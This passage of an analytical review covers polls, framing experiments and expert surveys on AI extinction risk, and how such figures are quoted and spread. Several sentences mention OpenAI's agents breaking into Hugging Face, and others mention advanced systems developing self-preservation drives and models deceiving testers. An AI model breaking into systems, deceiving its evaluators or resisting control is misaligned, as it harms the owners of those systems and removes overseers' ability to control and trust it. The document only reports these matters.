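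Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. AP-NORC uses a probability panel, whose members NORC selects at random and invites, while YouGov surveys people who have volunteered. A volunteer panel's margin of error is valid only if weighting by age, education and past vote makes the volunteers resemble the wider population. Some volunteers also answer carelessly or lie. Andrew Mercer, Courtney Kennedy and Scott Keeter reported in 2024 that 12% of adults under 30 in one such sample claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Such answers cast doubt on the finding that 17% call the destruction of humanity almost certain, and on YouGov's 2023 finding that people under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to fear extinction by AI. But the use of volunteers cannot fully explain these results, since AP-NORC's probability panel also showed more worry among the young,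 and the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction came from another randomly recruited panel.

Some sponsors are campaigners who want a particular answer. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults and announced a "strong consensus" against developing superhuman AI before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, a position 64% of respondents held. The survey combined text messages with an online panel, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Such a poll can still be accurate, and this one fits the general wish for caution that AP-NORC and Quinnipiac found. The sponsor is more likely to influence the choice of questions. Few people will object to waiting until something is safe, but a company that wanted the opposite result could ask whether the country should delay cures for cancer, which few people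 would support.

Definitions have a similar effect. In a later survey of 1,000 registered voters, Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Respondents might have been less hostile if the definition had mentioned only that it excelled at scientific research.

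### Concern and salience

Mousicos suggests that such fears could influence who controls Congress, but that depends on how much they matter to voters compared with other issues. In the 2023 Reuters and Ipsos poll, a majority agreed that AI could threaten humankind, yet people worried more about crime and the economy. To measure how much AI matters to voters, pollsters have to ask people to rank it against rent, health care and immigration, or use exit polls to ask what decided their vote.

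There is some evidence that the warnings have changed what people do. Opinium found in September 2026 that almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most had only cut down, and people's accounts of their own habits are unreliable. Using a chatbot less is also a private decision that requires little sacrifice, whereas choosing a candidate because of AI may mean giving up something else the voter wants.

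## Experiments on how people respond to different accounts of AI risk

Experiments can show whether an account of AI risk changes people's minds, which polls and counts of articles cannot. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, give each group a different text, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' answers that is too large for chance to explain must come from the texts. Most of this research on AI is recent, and one set of experiments tests the distraction claim directly.

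### Headlines about extinction and concern about present harms

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with a few opening lines: one group read about existential threats, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

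The first experiment took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. In the first, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi call this rating "capability", but they came to suspect that it mixed up a harm's probability with its severity. In the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood (whether the harm would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be), and in the third they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

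The table compares people who read about existential threats with people who read nothing. Its approximate 95% intervals are calculated from the p-values that Hoes and Gilardi published for these effects. Where the published p-value is 0.00, the table gives the widest interval consistent with that value. The adjusted p-values account for the testing of 69 hypotheses, which Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance.

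| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect in points | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
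| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential threats made people more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not make them less concerned about present harms in the first or third experiment. The intervals from the third allow for a fall of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales, so any distraction from present harms there was very slight. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause present harms rose. Perhaps any bad news about AI has this effect, since the comparison group read no news.

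One result from the second experiment does suggest distraction. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, an effect that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after adjustment. The third experiment, meant partly as a check on the second, found a small rise instead. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. But the results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and it isn't clear why. Half of the second sample was British, and its participants each rated one statement about present harms, while those in the third rated several.

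Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because an existential harm could end humanity. But people can't show on a scale that stops at ten that they think one harm is a million times worse than another, so these ratings are a poor guide to how they would trade off the two.

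### What the headlines could not test

The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper claims more than experiments with five headlines can establish. Participants read the headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards. By February 2024, warnings about extinction had been in the news for almost a year, so the people who read nothing had probably heard them already, and the experiments measured the effect of hearing them once more. Someone who sees such warnings every day for months might become numb to them or stop thinking about anything else. Each group that read headlines also saw only one side, and the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman have found, on other subjects, that opposing frames often cancel each other out and that the effect of a frame can fade within weeks.

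The content of the warnings may also matter. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction claim, accept that a warning could cause some distraction if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist, and explicitly plays down current harms. The existential headlines dealt only with existential threats, but they did not tell readers that bias and fraud are trivial. An experiment with warnings that dismiss current harms would be a harder test.

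Critics' more basic reply is that the distraction they worry about occurs mainly in institutions. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that too much of the research on which policy relies comes from corporate laboratories or from academic groups with a disproportionate share of industry money. In an editorial that year, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, the editors of *Nature* called for people to stop talking about a future doomsday and discuss "actual risks, and action to contain them". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

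This is a good reply because institutions, unlike survey respondents, have to choose between harms. No experiment has yet made editors, foundation staff or legislators choose, but researchers could randomly assign legislative aides to different briefings and ask them to divide ten hearings among twelve subjects.

Still, Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken part of the critics' case, that warnings about extinction could harm the victims of present AI by making voters care less about them, which legislators would eventually notice. The results make this look unlikely, at least for warnings of this sort. Hoes described the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

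### Substance and wording

The Zurich experiments varied the topic people read about. Other critics object to how people write about AI, above all to anthropomorphism, which Bareis and colleagues found throughout the academic literature on existential risk. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both substance and wording on 815 Americans between January and May 2026.

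Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. Two groups read versions written in human terms, with the wording that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the wording for the other two was that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read extracts from articles on catastrophic risk, including one that compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. All participants answered questions before and after reading.

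The difference in wording had little or no effect. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other. The articles about catastrophe, in contrast, made readers think worse of AI's effect on society and have less faith in safety testing. The statistical evidence for the first change was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. For safety testing it was 37. (A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change.)

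Readers of the catastrophe articles did not clearly become more worried about losing control of AI, although losing control is central to most such warnings. They also did not seem to place less blame on developers when an AI system did harm. This is evidence against Heidy Khlaaf's argument about talk of rogue machines and corporate responsibility, but it is weak. The Bayes factor in favour of no change was 3.3, and one scenario that readers judged involved a restaurant chatbot that gave the wrong opening hours. People might assign blame differently after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

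The design also has a weakness. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. Readers may have seemed to lose faith in safety testing simply because the second set of questions prompted more doubtful answers. The single, general question about society does not have this problem.

A German experiment with 862 people found a slightly different effect of wording. An article that presented AI as progress led to more trust in AI than one that presented it as a risk, and machine-like language increased trust further. The two findings can both be right because the measures were different. Explaining what AI is may have more effect than changing verbs. *Methods Supplement* (2026), from FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that tests language for public debate, describes interviews,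 group sessions and survey experiments with 8,255 adults. In one part, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed, and FrameWorks reports that the two best definitions made people less inclined to think of AI as sentient or conscious.

### Concern and willingness to act

A warning that raises concern may still not lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages by asking 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This technique, called maximum difference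 scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-last of the six themes in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

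The method can only rank messages against one another, so it can't show how many of the 18, if any, would move people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that line, its average rose to zero, the middle of the scale. A better sentence about extinction might also have raised the average for existential risk.

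Participants also did not have to sign a petition. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people who cared deeply about losing their jobs rarely saw it as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that people chose most often as a reason to act may therefore not be the one that gets them to act. A campaign could test this by randomly assigning voters different appeals and counting the letters their representatives receive.

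Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra for the agency Blue State and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations. They wrote the paper to find out how to mobilise the public. They believe the danger of extinction is real and say that early warnings of it moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see such warnings fail. But they did have a strategy to support, since Seismic's polling in five countries that June had already pointed them towards jobs and relationships, and they describe the message test as validation. A separate test would be more convincing if the people running it had no campaign in mind and wrote the messages themselves.

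Their psychological explanation is weaker than their ranking. They suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers unconnected to their own lives, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown this directly for AI. The first suggestion fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that readers of headlines about existential risk took the danger more seriously. Readers might accept a warning and still see nothing useful they could do about it.

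Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners begin with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win general measures, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, which would also reduce catastrophic risk. The summary in Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* says this approach creates the conditions for successful regulatory change. The paper itself expresses less confidence and warns that reform could stop at parental controls for chatbots.

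The advice also raises a problem for the test of reason-giving. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about children because that message tests better may be giving voters a good reason that isn't the campaigner's own. Coalitions often do this, and parents can judge a law on chatbots for themselves. The practice is harder to defend when the law contains powers that only make sense as protection against a catastrophe nobody has mentioned.

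### A book talk at Harvard

Hearing an hour of argument might persuade people more than reading a page of headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

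Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both questionnaires. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies developed it largely unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, partly because the questionnaire offered ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people moving from one range to the next could shift the median by 20 points. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

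People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of 15 such people, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers may simply have had more to learn, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk. People who had just discovered how much there was to know might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have before the talk.

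The study had no control group, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice or sitting in a room where most people seemed worried. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who left early or skipped the second questionnaire may have been less impressed than those who completed it. Soares was also one of the study's two researchers.

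These problems would matter less if the ticket office had asked a random half of the audience for their estimate before the talk and the other half afterwards. The survey does show that some newcomers will change their minds in one evening, though most people in the room did not. The probabilities are also conditional. The 70% applies to a world in which hardly anyone restrains AI companies, and a journalist who leaves that out repeats the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann complained of.

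### Who gives the warning

The audience at Harvard could not separate the argument from the man who made it. Researchers call information about who supports a view a source cue, or a party cue if the source is a political party. YouGov ran a small, early experiment on source cues about AI in 2023, in which naming the technology leaders who wanted a pause hardly changed support for one. Researchers have since randomised both the content and the source of messages about AI's environmental effects. No published experiment seems to have done the same for extinction warnings with party politicians as the sources.

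Without an experiment, the evidence on party cues is only suggestive. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) finds that supporters of the Greens in Germany and of the Democrats in the United States are more likely than other parties' supporters to favour moderating AI systems, and attributes this to signals from party leaders. But the pattern could also arise because people choose parties that share their opinions. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) offers some evidence against party cues as the explanation, because support for legal requirements depended largely on whether respondents thought existing European rules went far enough. That study is also correlational, and a person's party may influence whether they think the rules are adequate.

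Public opinion may not have settled yet. According to one comment the Annenberg Public Policy Center published with its survey, "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do," so a party-cue experiment would be most useful now. If researchers gave Republicans the same warning with Hawley's endorsement, with Trump's dismissal, or with no name attached, they could find out whether Trump's attitude has held down conservatives' concern, which is unclear from the polls.

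Trust in scientists poses a different problem for people who warn of catastrophe. In a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue, but the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believe AI science has unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted views of climate science much better than views of AI.

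An AI scientist who warns of disaster may therefore start with less trust than a climate scientist but lose less of it along party lines. People may also distrust AI scientists because they think the technology is dangerous. If so, a warning that convinces them of the danger could make them less likely to believe the next one. Only an experiment that varied the speaker and measured trust afterwards could show whether this happens.

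### The race with China

Researchers have been running experiments on the account of AI as a race between nations for longer than on most other accounts. A 2019 report on American opinion included a survey experiment on an arms race with China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, concluded from it that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. GovAI also warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tension between the two countries.

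Pollsters now often ask about the trade-off between restricting AI and staying ahead of China, and the answers vary with the wording. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most American voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a plurality considered Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI a greater danger to American safety than rapid AI development. The group concluded that the Chinese threat could soften support for restrictions, although only a minority favored rapid development. Neither pollster randomly assigned different wordings within one sample, so differences in date and respondents could explain part of the contrast.

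The race frame probably works better on some people than on others. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead in AI. The frame could therefore have a large effect on Republicans even if an experiment found a modest effect on average.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot in which 42 well-informed people considered a story about an AI-driven conflict between nations. The estimated chance that the United States and China would at some point pause AI development together rose from 13% to 19%, and that of a jointly monitored international project rose from 13% to 20%. This runs against securitization theory, which implies that fear of a rival makes cooperation look naive. But with so few people the rise could easily be chance, and people can expect cooperation without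 wanting it.

Larger experiments can measure which rules people want. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between hypothetical policies whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied this method in seven countries and found that people generally preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This fits the polls on falling behind for the sake of safety, but the respondents did not hear a minister claim that the other side was cheating, as they might in a real political debate.

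### The experiments compared

| Work | Design | Outcome | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Three randomised experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain | Ratings of the capability, likelihood and impact of AI harms | More belief in catastrophic harm, no consistent fall in concern about present harms | One exposure, individuals only |
| Hou and colleagues | Randomised comparison of wording; before-and-after test of catastrophe articles; 815 Americans | Views on blame, control, work, safety tests and society | Wording mattered little; catastrophe articles lowered opinions of AI | No control comparison for the 97 readers of catastrophe articles |
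| Trippenbach and colleagues | Forced choice among 18 messages, 1,063 Americans | Which message would most encourage action | Jobs first, children second, existential risk last | Relative ranking by campaigners, with no observed action |
| Kestin and Soares | Survey before and after a talk, 89 people | Estimated probability of extinction or similar loss | Mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | No control group, self-selected audience |
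| *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* | Pilot with a story about conflict, 42 people | Estimated chance of a joint pause by the United States and China | Rose from 13% to 19% | Far too few people |
| *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | Conjoint experiment in seven countries | Preferred features of AI rules | Safety over innovation, international over national rules | Imaginary policies, with no opposing campaign |

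## Who counts as an expert: surveys and studies of the AI safety community

People usually judge experts by their results, such as whether a forecaster's predictions came true or an engineer's bridge stayed up. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, so people who speak about it with authority must get that authority elsewhere, such as from a job at a leading AI company, technical skill, years of work on alignment theory, or a survey that combines their opinion with a thousand others.

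In September 2026, people were treated as experts mainly because of their jobs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Insiders have used systems that outsiders haven't seen, which helps them judge what AI can do. That access helps much less with the rest of the argument, such as whether a more capable system would seek power or whether governments would react in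 time.

Insiders who warn the public are also a selected group. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits the sample is unrepresentative, with too many safety staff.

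Surveys are meant to correct for this, but their organizers decide whom to invite. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rank AI risks and say who should deal with them. With support from the Future of Life Institute, the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. These people know how governments handle dangerous weapons but have no special insight into whether alignment will work.

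### What AI researchers answered

Polls of AI researchers predate the public debate about AI risk. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that very capable machines would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom both worked at the time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was developing his argument that superintelligence might destroy humanity.

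The best-known series of surveys began in 2016. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group, has led four rounds, and since 2023 her team has written to every author it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues. The latest round came out in September 2026, in the middle of the argument that Coxon started. Newspapers reported it as news, but the researchers had answered in December 2024 (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round.

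| | 2023 round | December 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | by 2047 | by 2042 |
| Even chance that every occupation can be automated | by 2116 | by 2098 |

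The team asked respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It used three versions of the question for different respondents, including one with a 100-year limit and another that mentioned loss of control. With all three versions combined, 51% of respondents in the latest round gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

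In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the latest round, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. A larger share, 72%, favoured more research on AI safety.

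When asked what might go wrong in the next thirty years, researchers worried most about false information, which 83% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion, at 77%. Only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio describes, 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. Both results can be right, because a person may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry mostly about deepfakes.

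### Why the median is weak evidence

The answers varied widely around the median of 10%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that outsiders can defer to a consensus, but that there is none here. At the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99%, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has said less than 1%. They cannot both be well calibrated, and the survey does not show which of them to believe.

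The median's rise from 5% to 10% also makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a modest share of respondents change their minds. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

Answers depend on wording too. Researchers in the latest round expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. The second outcome ought to follow quickly from the first, and Grace's team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. A different survey produced a more worrying result, which Grace discusses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. When the people running it gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates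 of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have observed this only once, and that someone who means one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a fair defence of the median, but it doesn't show how many respondents had a particular number in mind before they were asked.

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts approached for the latest round did not answer. In the comments on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Christiano estimated how nonresponse could have skewed the 2023 round, in which about 40% gave a figure of 10% or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, the true share would be about 20%. The same correction would cut the latest round's 51% to about 26%. People can decline because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for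 the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he read the 2023 questions and refused to answer because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and some asked him to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything.

Grace has good evidence that this bias is smaller than critics suppose. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so worried activists joining in large numbers can't explain the result. But a median can still hide dissent, because it leaves out people who decline to give an estimate. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för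 möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others called it low, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. The last of these answers may be the most expert.

Even a survey with a perfect sample would measure only opinion. Averaging many guesses improves accuracy when people make independent errors, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. AI researchers read the same papers and argue with the same colleagues, so they may well make the same errors.

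Grace claims less for the survey than many who quote it. She calls the figures rough estimates and says they are useful because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI was worried, a claim the survey does refute. She also argues that every policy rests on a guess about the future, and that a guess by thousands of relatively well-informed people is often better than an unacknowledged one by whoever is in charge. Both points support investigating the danger, but they would not justify using the 10% figure in a calculation that compares a policy to prevent extinction with a programme that would save a million lives.

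### How the number travels

The figure quickly loses its qualifications in public debate. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of MIRI said that the median researcher in the survey saw about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if its development continues. The survey question did not specify that development continues, and it covered permanent disempowerment as well as death. Grace admits that the wording leaves it unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and she thinks the share may be low. Listeners who hear "kills us all" will imagine a narrower and more final outcome than many respondents did.

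A survey's median estimate of catastrophic AI risk is persuasive because it is short, comes from people who know the technology, and sounds like a measurement. It also lets a speaker say something frightening without defending it, by relying on the authority of researchers who aren't present. Listeners can hardly argue with the estimate if they aren't given the reasons behind it.

Chatbots may now be repeating the AI Impacts survey's figure. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey's question to 241 language models on 6 November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the 0% to 70% given by the middle 90% of researchers in the 2023 round. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers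 probably reflect published human estimates and choices made in training. If so, a citizen who asks several chatbots would get answers that seem to agree independently but partly come from one disputed survey. Researchers who consult the same chatbots could then pass the figure on.

Smaller surveys get similar treatment. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* put the almost 40% who wanted slower development in its headline. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. Even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. Nearly half of them also expected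 AI to be good for humanity in the long run, which neither headline mentioned.

### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with research or professional experience in AI how far they agreed with nine statements, to find reasons for expert disagreement that probability estimates don't show. Their opinions tended to cluster into two views. One was that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, that people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. The other was that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

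Field reports that 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the detailed results), but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. In agreeing with the first, they may have meant only that a careful engineer thinks about the worst case.

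Field also asked about technical terms, including instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew more about it were slightly less likely to think catastrophic risks exaggerated (a correlation of –0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers).

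Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. That could be true of some people, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn its vocabulary. The sample also included safety researchers, who know these terms because of their work. Field's experiment offers little support for the inference. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story about AI, and the warnings had no clear effect on their opinions. However, a few minutes' reading teaches much less than studying alignment theory would, and only 87 people took part in the experiment.

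### AI safety as an epistemic community

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas popularized the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share beliefs and methods and whose advice policymakers rely on. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues applied it to AI safety in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) and existential risk have merged into one such community. In their account, it sustains itself by recruiting members and producing knowledge at the same time.

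Ahmed and colleagues examine the AI safety community's online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might discover the subject on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss alignment in long posts, and then get advice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that directs graduates towards work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. A fellowship or a prize essay can lead to a job. Forecasters supply the dates and probabilities that make the work seem urgent, and researchers share much of their work as posts and preprints without waiting for journal publication. A few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, have funded much of this. Because members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, Ahmed and colleagues expect the community to keep its influence on public debate.

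The fellowship that funded Field's study also supplied most of the safety researchers who answered it. Grace acknowledges that her affiliations connect her to the safety community, but when she varied the institutional logos on her survey invitations in 2022, she noticed no systematic difference in who replied. She and her colleagues have also published two rounds of the survey in a peer-reviewed journal, where people outside the community could assess their methods.

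None of this shows that the community is wrong or that its forecasts are too high. Cardiologists also share training, funders and conferences, and critics of the AI industry have their own institutes, foundations and meetings. But when cardiologists share a mistaken belief, records of patient deaths can eventually reveal it. Alignment researchers can test some claims, such as whether a model deceives its testers, but they can't check a forecast of extinction this way, so a mistake shared across the network could last a long time. Ahmed and colleagues give a good reason to want outside critics to examine the forecasts and funders to pay them for it.

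### Present harms and catastrophic risk

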